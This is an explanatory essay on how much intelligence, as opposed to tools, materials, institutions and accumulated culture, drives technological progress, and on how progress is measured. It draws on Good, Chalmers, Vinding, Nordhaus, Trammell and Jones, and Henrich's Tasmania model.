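# How much intelligence drives technological progress, and how the definition of progress changes the answer

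## What does it mean to say that intelligence drives technological progress?

Technological progress is the growth in what people can make and do with their knowledge and tools. Economists, historians and AI researchers disagree about its causes, and much of the disagreement concerns intelligence, the ability of a mind or a machine to reason, learn and plan. Some hold that intelligence is the main cause of new technology, so that far more of it would bring far more technology. Others hold that it is one input among several, and that tools, materials, energy, experiments, institutions and the laws of physics limit progress at least as much.

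The dispute matters most for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two people who expect the same AI system in the same year can still disagree completely about what it would do to the world. In 2026 the economist Noah Smith pointed out in the newsletter Noahpinion that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved for 87 years, while daily life and productivity growth looked much as they had before. Smith added that many people in the technology industry find it almost unthinkable that intelligence is "just one production factor among many".

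### Good's argument and its unstated premise

The classic case for intelligence as the main cause comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
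2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good had already predicted in 1959 that after such an explosion, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

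Good's argument moves from what a machine could design to what would then exist. This step relies on an unstated premise that the ability to design is what limits progress, so that everything else a better machine requires will turn up about as fast as the designs do. But besides a design, a better computer needs mined materials, a factory, the equipment inside the factory and a great deal of electricity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that people may speed up each of these, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

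Even in design work, ability may not increase in proportion to intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument and found that it depends mostly on one assumption, which he named the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold over fifty generations. Looking for weak points, Chalmers also considered a case in which the same first gain of 10% is followed by gains of 5%, 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

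The thesis could also fail because intelligence and design ability are different things. Chalmers defended it partly by comparing Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average person: a fairly small difference in design capacity, and then on one side a computer and on the other nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this slides from one quantity to another. Many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing and yet much worse at designing intelligent systems. (Thorstad also objects that one episode from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay waiting, is poor evidence about a process that has to continue through many rounds.)

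Even if the proportionality thesis held, it would imply only that machines would become more intelligent. Getting better medicines or cheaper energy from them would take another step. Chalmers notes that some abilities may amplify themselves, most obviously programming, since better programmers can write better programming systems, but that the ability to do science may not. An explosion in programming ability would improve science only as far as scientific ability rises with programming ability. So Good's missing premise has to hold for building AI, and again for every other field where people expect AI to bring progress.

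Economists who model the process reach a similar conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and shows that it may not if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input interrupts the self-improvement loop.

### Two senses of intelligence and two models of progress

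Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "intelligence". Magnus Vinding, who wrote *Reflections on Intelligence*, separates two. In the narrow sense, intelligence is individual cognitive ability, which IQ tests try to measure. In the broad sense, which Vinding takes from formal definitions of machine intelligence, it is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal-achieving capacity" is a clearer name for the broad sense, because a whole society can have it, including through its tools and organisation.

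People agree that cognitive ability contributes to the capacity to achieve goals, but they disagree about how much of that capacity it makes up. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever people, but also cranes, steel, fuel, and thousands of workers who must be coordinated and paid. Vinding bases two deliberately crude models on this disagreement, and they differ on four points.

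| | Single-bottleneck model | Many-bottlenecks model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goal-achieving capacity that comes from individual cognitive ability | Very large | Rather modest |
| Role of human cognitive ability in limiting growth | By far the main bottleneck | A significant bottleneck among many |
| How machines overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth | Suddenly, perhaps in weeks or months | Gradually, over decades or even centuries |
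| Expected result | An economy that doubles in months or weeks | Growth roughly along existing trends |

In the single-bottleneck model, human minds limit progress until AI systems surpass them at enough cognitive tasks. After that, the AI systems' own abilities are the limit, which they can keep raising by improving themselves. In the many-bottlenecks model, the whole collection of tools has been slowly improving itself for centuries, as people have used each generation of instruments, engines and computers to build the next. Computers have calculated far better than any human since about 1950, but growth did not explode when they began to.

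Vinding treats the two models as ends of a spectrum and does not claim that either fits anyone exactly. Near the single-bottleneck end he places Good, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anna Salamon. Near the many-bottlenecks end he places the technology writer Ramez Naam, the futurist Max More, the forecaster Theodore Modis, the writer Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler fit neither model well, because they doubt that a single self-improving system will race ahead of everyone else but think AI is quite likely to bring explosive growth. Vinding himself leans toward the many-bottlenecks model.

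A person can reject intelligence as the single driver of progress and still forecast very fast progress, provided the other inputs grow quickly too. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, hold this view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower rose enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and the movement of people into cities also changed at about the same time, and Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered about as much. Both founders expect explosive economic growth from AI, but they think it will come from many changes that reinforce one another, with clever machines as one part.

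### Why the broad sense makes the claim nearly true by definition

If "intelligence" means the capacity to achieve goals, the claim that intelligence drives technological progress is hard to deny but uninformative. Technology is a means of achieving goals, so the claim means roughly that as a society becomes more able to achieve its goals, it gains better means of achieving them. A better microscope, a patent law that works, a new copper mine and a gifted physicist would all count as increases in intelligence, and no historical evidence could count against the claim.

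It is a mistake to accept the claim in the broad sense and then apply it in the narrow one, as in this argument: "Intelligence built the modern world, this machine has more intelligence than we do, so this machine will build a far more advanced world." The first premise is defensible only if "intelligence" includes the mines and the patent law, which the machine in the second premise doesn't have.

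The boundary of what counts as intelligence is easy to shift without noticing. Chalmers says one way to exceed present human intelligence is to leave the brain as it is and surround it with ever more sophisticated technology, creating an "extended mind". By that definition, a better laboratory directly raises intelligence. Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. He acknowledges in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or might instead mean that the system never had the capacity. Which of these we choose matters little for Chalmers's purposes, but it is central to the question of what limits technology.

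A defender of Good can answer that a sufficiently capable mind would soon acquire the tools and the mines as well. That may be right, but it is a claim about how quickly cognitive ability turns into the capacity to achieve goals, and it needs evidence. We need separate terms for the two even to state the claim, so from here on "intelligence" has the narrow sense of cognitive ability.

In this narrow sense, a thousand equally able minds do not amount to more intelligence than one, although they may get more done. Smith emphasises this distinction because a company can add AI workers by building data centres, while the supply of human workers depends on the birth rate. The narrow sense also leaves open how much higher intelligence can go. Chollet, whom Smith quotes, thinks of intelligence as the efficiency of a conversion, which has an upper limit, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder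 rather than a tower taller. If Chollet is right, a machine may not be able to become much more intelligent in this sense than the cleverest humans, even if it is faster and has more memory.

### Necessary, historical and marginal contributions

A brilliant engineer without a workshop can design water pumps but never produce one, and a well-equipped workshop with nobody in it produces no new pumps either. People ask at least three different questions about a case like this, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to all.

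The claim that intelligence drives technological progress could mean that progress requires intelligence. It clearly does, but it also requires tools. Progress would stop without either one, so showing that something is necessary doesn't tell us which matters more. Arguments for the importance of tools have the same problem. Vinding observes that if combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, the economy would have shrunk. That is surely right, but it shows only that the world of 1950 needed engines, not that more engines would have led to more inventions.

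*How much of past progress does intelligence explain?* Suppose an engineer's output rises from one new pump a year to four over a decade. If the engineer became no more intelligent but got better machine tools, the tools explain the whole increase, even though no pump would exist without the engineer's intelligence. An input that stayed the same cannot account for a change. Vinding's main historical argument has this form. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and culture have changed enormously. This is a strong argument about the past, but it leaves the future more open than it may seem to. Individual ability barely changed over that period, so the historical record contains little information about what a large rise in it would do.

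Forecasts about superintelligence depend on how much more progress additional intelligence would bring now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this quantity the "marginal returns to intelligence". Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces his illustration, in which an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes have run out. Although Amodei accepts that other inputs can limit what intelligence achieves, he expects AI to fit as much as a century of biological progress into about a decade. His optimism therefore depends on a judgement about how scarce those other inputs are.

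A driver is an input whose increase raises progress, while a bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress now. Writers on this subject tend to use the two words interchangeably. If every pilot needs exactly one plane, only the scarcer of the two is a driver, and only until the other runs short. In most real cases, though, more of one input helps even when another is scarce. A spare pilot can fly the second shift, and a clever engineer can get more out of a poor lathe. Several inputs can then be drivers at once, some much stronger than others.

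### Measuring the contribution with elasticity

Economists express the strength of a driver as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more intelligence produces 0.5% more inventions, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 as intelligence increased, ten times the intelligence would produce about 3.2 times as many inventions (ten to the power 0.5). With an elasticity of 0.2, it would produce about 1.6 times as many, and with an elasticity of 1, ten times as many. Intelligence drives progress in all three cases, so saying that it does leaves the size of the effect unspecified.

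But elasticities seldom stay constant. Suppose the engineer spends six months of each year designing a pump and six months building it. If greater ability makes the design work 1% faster, output rises by about 0.5%. If it makes the design work ten times faster, the whole job takes 6.6 months and output rises from one pump a year to 1.8. The elasticity is then only about 0.09, because design takes up only about 9% of the time. A hundredfold speed-up gives 1.98 pumps a year, and faster design alone can never give more than two, because building each pump still takes six months. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's site, describes a similar levelling-off for a whole economy, which it divides into an intelligence sector and a physical sector that depend on each other.

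One objection is that a clever enough engineer would redesign the workshop too, and the definition allows for this. An elasticity holds the other inputs fixed, which is reasonable over a month but much less so over twenty years. This is why Amodei's full question, which the economist Benjamin Jones placed at the head of a paper, has two parts: how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale.

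Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated the marginal return to intelligence in AI research. Since coding agents arrived, they find, each one-unit rise on a common index of AI capability has made this research about 9% more productive. They calculate that the gain would need to be at least 15% for progress to keep speeding up without more people or computing power, though it has been rising.

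The elasticity also depends on which output is measured, even when the engineer's ability is the same, so the output has to be stated. If the output is finished drawings, the elasticity with respect to design ability is close to 1. For working prototypes, it starts at 0.5. It is probably lower still for pumps that farmers use, because those also depend on factories, prices and spare parts.

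## What counts as technological progress, and how is it measured?

Since the effect of extra intelligence depends on the output, we have to decide which outputs count as progress. Philosophers have approached this by asking what technology is, while economists and engineers have mostly picked something they could measure.

### Knowledge, artifacts, and artifacts with their users

In *Technical Systems and Technical Progress* (1998), the philosopher Quintanilla describes three views of technology. On the cognitive view, technology is practical knowledge based on science, and it progresses when people learn how to design more and better things. On the instrumental view, technology is a stock of useful artifacts, and progress depends on how many human needs they can satisfy and how important those needs are. Quintanilla prefers a "praxiological" view, in which the basic unit is an artifact together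 with its users and the materials they apply it to. A washing machine, for example, needs dirty clothes, water, soap, electricity and somebody to load it and choose a programme. On this view, technology progresses when people gain more power to control the world as they want.

The same event can count as progress under one of these views but not another. If a chemist works out how to make a better detergent but no firm produces it, knowledge has grown but the stock of artifacts hasn't. If a firm ships washing machines to villages without electricity, the stock has grown but nobody can do anything new.

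Quintanilla thinks progress has two dimensions, innovation and efficiency. Innovation extends technology to parts of reality that it did not reach before, as the first X-ray machine did when it let doctors see inside a living body. Quintanilla suggests that one could measure it as the distance between how things stand and how the new system is meant to make them, but offers no formula. For efficiency there is one. Let O be the set of results that the users intend and R the set of results that the system actually produces. Then

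- effectiveness = |O ∩ R| / |O|, the share of the intended results that the system achieves;
- efficiency = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|, the intended results that it achieves, divided by everything that the users intended or the system produced.

Suppose a washing machine should remove dirt, remove smells, spare the fabric and spin the clothes nearly dry. It does everything except the spinning, and it also produces loud noise and dirty water. Its effectiveness is 3/4 and its efficiency is 3/6. A better spin cycle raises effectiveness to 1 and efficiency to 4/6. Effectiveness can't go any higher, but silencing the machine raises efficiency to 4/5.

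Now take a pesticide whose only purpose is to kill the insects on a crop. It kills them all, but it also kills bees, kills fish in the nearby stream and leaves a residue in the soil. Its effectiveness is a perfect 1 and its efficiency is 1/4. (Quintanilla's own examples of this pattern include DDT and killing flies with sledgehammers.)

Quintanilla wanted a measure that does not depend on prices or on anyone's preferences. One user may care most about white clothes and another about saving water, but both can agree on what the washing machine does. However, the measure depends on how results are counted. If the pesticide kills twenty species of fish, we could count that as one result or as twenty, and its efficiency would be 1/4 or 1/23. The formula does not specify which count is right. Weighting each result by its importance could address this, but would make the measure depend on preferences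 again.

The Finnish philosopher Niiniluoto (1984), who holds that science and technology have different aims and patterns of progress, accepted that preferences matter. In a passage quoted by Quintanilla, he says that we can speak unambiguously of progress in tractors or semiconductors once we have agreed on what makes a good one and how much each quality counts. When two groups disagree about the weight of harmful side effects, their evaluations become "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common scale for comparison. A farmer and a beekeeper may agree on every fact about a pesticide but disagree about whether it is progress. Carvajal Villaplana (2022), in *Progreso tecnológico sí; pero de otra manera*, similarly argues that technical improvement is obvious but its direction is much harder to establish once effects on society and the environment are considered.

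### Counting patents and measuring performance

Counts of papers and patents fit the cognitive view because they roughly measure new knowledge. They are easy to collect, but they give a trivial patent the same weight as a great one. Philosophers who define scientific progress as the number of solved problems face the same objection, because nobody has a good way to weigh a large problem against a small one (Shan 2022, *The Functional Approach*).

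Patent counts are also a poor guide to how fast a technology improves. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that perform one function using one body of knowledge. The number of patents in a domain explained only about 2% of the variation in yearly improvement. Network management software had about 60,000 patents and an estimated improvement rate of 229% a year, while enzyme reactions for making or detecting biological molecules had about as many patents but an estimated rate of 5.6%. Because these figures compare different domains, they don't rule out that extra research could speed up improvement within any one of them.

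To measure improvement directly, engineers choose a figure for performance, such as the power of a motor per kilogram or the computer memory that a dollar buys. Over long periods these figures tend to grow exponentially:

Q(t) = Q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀))

Here Q₀ is performance in some starting year t₀, and k is the yearly improvement rate. Good records of performance exist for only about 30 domains. For the rest, Singh and colleagues estimated k from how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network, using a relationship fitted on the domains with records.

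The average estimate was 19% a year, which doubles performance in about four years. More than 60% of domains improved by less than 12.5% a year, and the twenty fastest all involved software. Handles, towing hitches and candles were among the slowest, at just under 3%. Only 201 domains beat the 36.5% a year of integrated circuits, the technology behind Moore's law. Progress in computers is therefore very unusual among technologies.

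This measure holds the function fixed, so it leaves out the first appearance of a new function. It also usually leaves out side effects, so a pesticide that kills more insects per dollar scores better regardless of its effect on bees. And it can miss much of the improvement from replacing one technology with another. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, British candles went from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900. (A lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour, and a candle gives about 13 lumens.) But the average for all British lighting rose from 30 in 1700 to 25,000 in 2000, mainly because people moved from candles to gas and then to electricity, so a study of candles alone would miss nearly all of the improvement.

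### Levels and growth rates

A technology's level is how good it is at a given moment, and its growth rate is how fast it is improving. The economist William Nordhaus traced both for artificial light over thousands of years. As part of this work, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned firewood, then burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the glow with a light meter.

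The think tank AIER quotes some of the resulting growth rates. The Palaeolithic oil lamp was perhaps ten times as efficient as an open fire, but it came so much later that the improvement averages 0.0004% a year. Between 1800 and 1992 efficiency rose about 900-fold, or 3.5% a year. Efficiency can also be high while hardly growing. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reports that the incandescent bulb changed little after the 1930s, although it was far better than anything before 1900.

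Greater intelligence could improve a technology once, or it could permanently raise the rate at which the technology improves. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year. A redesign could make it ten times better overnight, after which it would go back to improving by 2% a year. If its growth rate doubled to 4% instead, it would eventually overtake the redesigned version, but only after almost 120 years.

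### The frontier and its diffusion

Performance figures usually describe the frontier, the best that anyone can do. Diffusion, the spread of that ability into ordinary use, can lag by decades. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reproduces figures from Nordhaus showing that the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave about 68 lumens per watt, or 68,000 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly three times what the average British light source gave in 2000.

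*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) compares how fast 18 products spread in the United States with how fast their core technologies improved. Products whose core technology improved faster also spread faster, especially at the start. The correlation between improvement rate and adoption speed was 0.53 until 10% of potential users had the product, and 0.34 between 30% and 50%. Improvement did not slow down when adoption later did, so Woo and Magee attribute the slowdown to saturated markets.

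But their data also show that performance leaves much of the difference in adoption speed unexplained. Woo and Magee treat the electric motor as the core technology of refrigerators, washing machines and dishwashers, and its power per kilogram improved by about 3% a year. The adoption speeds they give imply that refrigerators took about 24 years from their launch in 1918 to reach half of US households, washing machines about 61 years from their launch in 1904, and dishwashers about 85 years. Price seems to account for some of the variation among the 18 products, since expensive household products tended to spread more slowly.

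Electric light had a slow start for other reasons. Thomas Edison's and Joseph Swan's bulbs went on sale in the 1880s, but Fouquet and Pearson find that electric light became cheaper than gaslight only in the 1920s. The gas industry had responded with a much better lamp, and electricity took time to become cheap. Gas had also spread unevenly, because many households could not afford to install the pipes until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s, about eighty years after gas lighting began. A superintelligence that designed a perfect lamp would move the frontier at once, but it would still have to get the lamp into people's homes.

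### Light in the economic statistics

Two centuries of British lighting look very different depending on the measure. The figures below come from Fouquet and Pearson, with money in 2000 prices. Spending is their price multiplied by their consumption. They warn that the early data are less reliable.

| | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Change, 1800–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million lumen-hours | £8,000 | £250 | £2.50 | 3,200-fold fall |
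| Light used per person (lumen-hours a year) | 1,100 | 255,000 | 13 million | About 12,000-fold rise |
| Spending on light per person | £9 | £64 | £33 | Less than fourfold rise |
| Income per person | £1,750 | £3,200 | £17,000 | Nearly tenfold rise |

Economists who want one number for technology often use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. To find its growth, they take the growth of output and subtract the growth of capital and of labour, each multiplied by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital receives a third of income and labour the other two-thirds. TFP growth is then 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%.

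TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it includes better machines and medicines, but also better management, economies of scale and every error in the other figures. Singh and colleagues trace this approach to the economist Robert Solow, whose 1957 work treated technology as a single black box. They note that such research measures the effects of technological change but doesn't necessarily explain its source.

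Even a large improvement in one industry can add little to TFP growth. An industry's contribution is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of spending. The price of light fell by about 4% a year for two centuries, but before about 1850 the British spent only around 1% of their income on it. If productivity rose roughly as fast as the price fell, light would have added about 0.04 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

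GDP per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more of the same machines. *Valuing health as development* adds that GDP per person does not capture health, education or how fairly income is shared.

Both TFP and GDP rely on price indexes to separate higher output from higher prices. New products make this hard. The BBC article gives the example of travel from Lisbon to Luanda by sailing ship, then steamship, then plane. If travellers willingly pay twice as much to fly, it would be odd to record that the cost of the journey has doubled, since they are buying a faster and more convenient trip. Similarly, a household that spends £10 a year on candles and later £10 a year on electric light may get a hundred times as much light, but a statistician who just starts recording electric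 light at its own price will count £10 worth of lighting in both years.

Nordhaus (1996) avoided this by pricing the light itself. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, he found that traditional price indexes understate the growth in light output since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. He suggests that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of wages and output as a whole. Light is an extreme case, though. Bread, for example, has not improved in the same way, so it would be a mistake to apply a correction this large to the whole economy.

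### Welfare and the value of a statistical life

Perfect price indexes would not make GDP a good measure of how well people live. Trammell and Jones, two economists at Stanford, show why with an economy that at first produces only food. In Trammell and Jones (2026), *When GDP Misleads*, the general problem is that real GDP handles new goods, better quality and changing patterns of spending badly. Their food example is in a preliminary set of slides from March 2026, and it goes like this:

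1. Productivity in food grows by 5% a year, and so does GDP.
2. Somebody invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1% a year.
3. People already have plenty of food, and more of it adds less and less to their lives, so they gradually spend more of their money on music.
4. GDP growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it falls from 5% towards 1%.

In a world where nobody invents the string quartet, GDP keeps growing by 5% and eventually becomes many times larger, but the people there are worse off.

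To measure welfare more directly, Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will give up to avoid a small risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure is $13.7 million, which means that people would each pay about $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. It does not mean that anyone would accept $13.7 million to die. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes dropping the term because it misleads people outside economics.

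A person who dies loses the well-being that the rest of their life would have brought, which Trammell and Jones call lifetime utility. The value of a statistical life is this loss in dollars, calculated by dividing lifetime utility by the extra well-being that one more dollar would bring. Lifetime utility therefore equals the value of a statistical life multiplied by the extra well-being from a dollar.

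Nobody can observe the well-being that a dollar brings, but economists can infer how fast it changes. If people can save at an interest rate i, and they discount future well-being at a rate ρ, they will keep shifting spending between years until the value of an extra dollar to them changes by ρ − i a year. This gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

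According to the slides, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year from 1940 to 2024, with ρ at 1% and i at 4.7%. These figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year. All the inputs can be in dollars unadjusted for inflation, so the method avoids the price indexes that Nordhaus criticised.

Trammell and Jones conclude that US lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations give only about a doubling. Those calculations assume a fixed relationship between spending and well-being in which each extra dollar matters less, so even enormous growth in spending does little for people who are already rich. Trammell and Jones think new goods explain much of the gap. For example, Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker, died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

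However, the fivefold figure is sensitive to the choice of interest rate. Each percentage point added to the rate takes a point off yearly growth, which over 84 years divides the total gain by about 2.3. If the right interest rate is 4 points above the rate on Treasury bills (short-term US government debt), lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The figures for shorter periods also look doubtful. In the slides, lifetime utility grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and shrank by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which would make American lives about a fifth worse over those 44 years. This may be partly because the series joins estimates from two sources at 1980.

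The value of a statistical life is uncertain. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that studies produce widely different values and that taking the median creates an illusion of scientific consensus. Trammell and Jones need only its growth rate, so an error that stayed proportionally the same from 1940 to 2024 would not affect their result, but a change in how researchers estimate the value would. Their measure also includes everything that makes people want to keep living, such as the climate and political freedom, so even with an exact figure we could not tell how much of the gain came from technology.

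## Did early technology come from cleverer minds or from accumulated culture?

Prices, patents and performance figures cover only the last few centuries. For earlier periods, researchers mostly judge technology by the tools that people left behind or early visitors described, counting how many kinds there were and how many parts each had. Such counts are a poor measure of welfare, but they can help show whether technology advanced because people's minds became cleverer.

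### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest difference in brains produced such an enormous difference in technology, minds somewhat better than ours might produce another just as large. Yudkowsky (2013) examines this comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but puts little weight on brain size. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the two brains work, because evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, whereas human evolution took millions of years.

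Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, so the gap in technology may not come entirely from a gap in individual ability, as the inference assumes. Yudkowsky points out that we can't credit better brains with any part of the gap that we already credit to population or writing. Chimpanzees do learn from one another. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group whose members combined their separate explorations into a new way of using a tool, which others then learned by watching. But communication alone probably wouldn't take them much further. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they might not understand linear algebra in a million years. As with the engineer and the workshop, there is no unique way to divide the credit when progress needs both individual ability and accumulated culture.

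The inference also assumes that a similar gain is still available above the human level. Here Yudkowsky has an argument from energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and keep the saving. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have kept bringing benefits. (This growth did not continue to the present: Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.)

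Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue instead that large brains evolved mainly to acquire and manage useful knowledge, which our ancestors increasingly got from other people. Some of that knowledge, such as how to hunt and cook, let them get the calories that a larger brain needed. Culture would then be a cause of human intelligence as well as a result of it, and the benefit of a bigger brain may have come more from learning what others knew than from inventing things.

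### How culture accumulates

The main alternative to cleverer minds as an explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Consider a village that fishes with spears:

1. Children learn to make spears by copying their parents, and later by copying whoever makes the best ones. They don't have to know why the design works.
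2. Most copies are a little worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The next generation copies those.
3. Somebody who knows about both spears and barbed hooks combines them into a barbed spear.
4. If the best spear makers die before anyone has learned from them, the village loses the technique. This happens more easily in a small village, where fewer people know it.

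Programming contests are a modern example of the second step. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 14 years of contests in which entrants could build on one another's code. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful big departures from it by 16 to 1. For the third step, *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which groups looked for the best combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones because they kept a wider variety of solutions to combine.

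Muthukrishna and Henrich compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. They point to explorers whose brains were as large as anyone's but who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked local know-how. They also note that at least 22 people had invented incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan. They acknowledge that these are only examples, and that nobody has systematically measured how much of invention comes from luck or from recombining existing ideas.

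Vinding's argument that technology changed while brains stayed the same size also has a weakness. If brain size is a poor guide to ability when we compare humans with chimpanzees, it is also a poor guide when we compare ourselves with our ancestors. Comparisons between peoples who lived at the same time are more useful, if their abilities were similar.

### Tasmania and a model of loss

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and isolated them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

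At least some of this difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. The cold, wet climate does not seem to explain the small toolkit, since foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder still, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven different tools. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

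Henrich explains the losses with a model in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short of that person's skill, and β how widely the copies vary. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from lucky copies, which is larger in a bigger population because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Skill improves only if N is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577).

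If β is 1, a simple skill with an α of 6 needs about 230 learners to survive, and a harder one with an α of 8 needs about 1,700. With 4,000 learners, both improve. With 800, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, the simple skill still improves, but more slowly, and the harder one decays. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

Henrich assumes that cognitive ability is the same in all human populations, so his model can't show that ability is unimportant. In fact, it implies that ability matters. If slightly better learning lowered α for the harder skill from 8 to 7, keeping the skill would take only about 620 learners, so a population of 800 could do it. Growing the population 2.7-fold would have the same effect.

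Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both Henrich's model and the history. They say bone points are the only artifacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the reverse of what the model predicts.

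Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled person. If everyone learned only from their parents, the effect of population would disappear. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that a little learning from experts is enough to preserve the effect. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skills then improve or decay more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. They cite the Aka, Central African foragers who learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. They leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so the model is better defended here than the Tasmanian case that inspired it.

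### Population and toolkits in Oceania

Islands make a better test because researchers can compare many of them and estimate how much contact each had with the others. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten societies around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Islands with larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71.

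Ten societies is a small sample, and other studies disagree. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two, including the one on Oceania, supported the population explanation. Four of the other six found a link only with environmental risk, with people making more elaborate tools where a failed hunt could lead to starvation.

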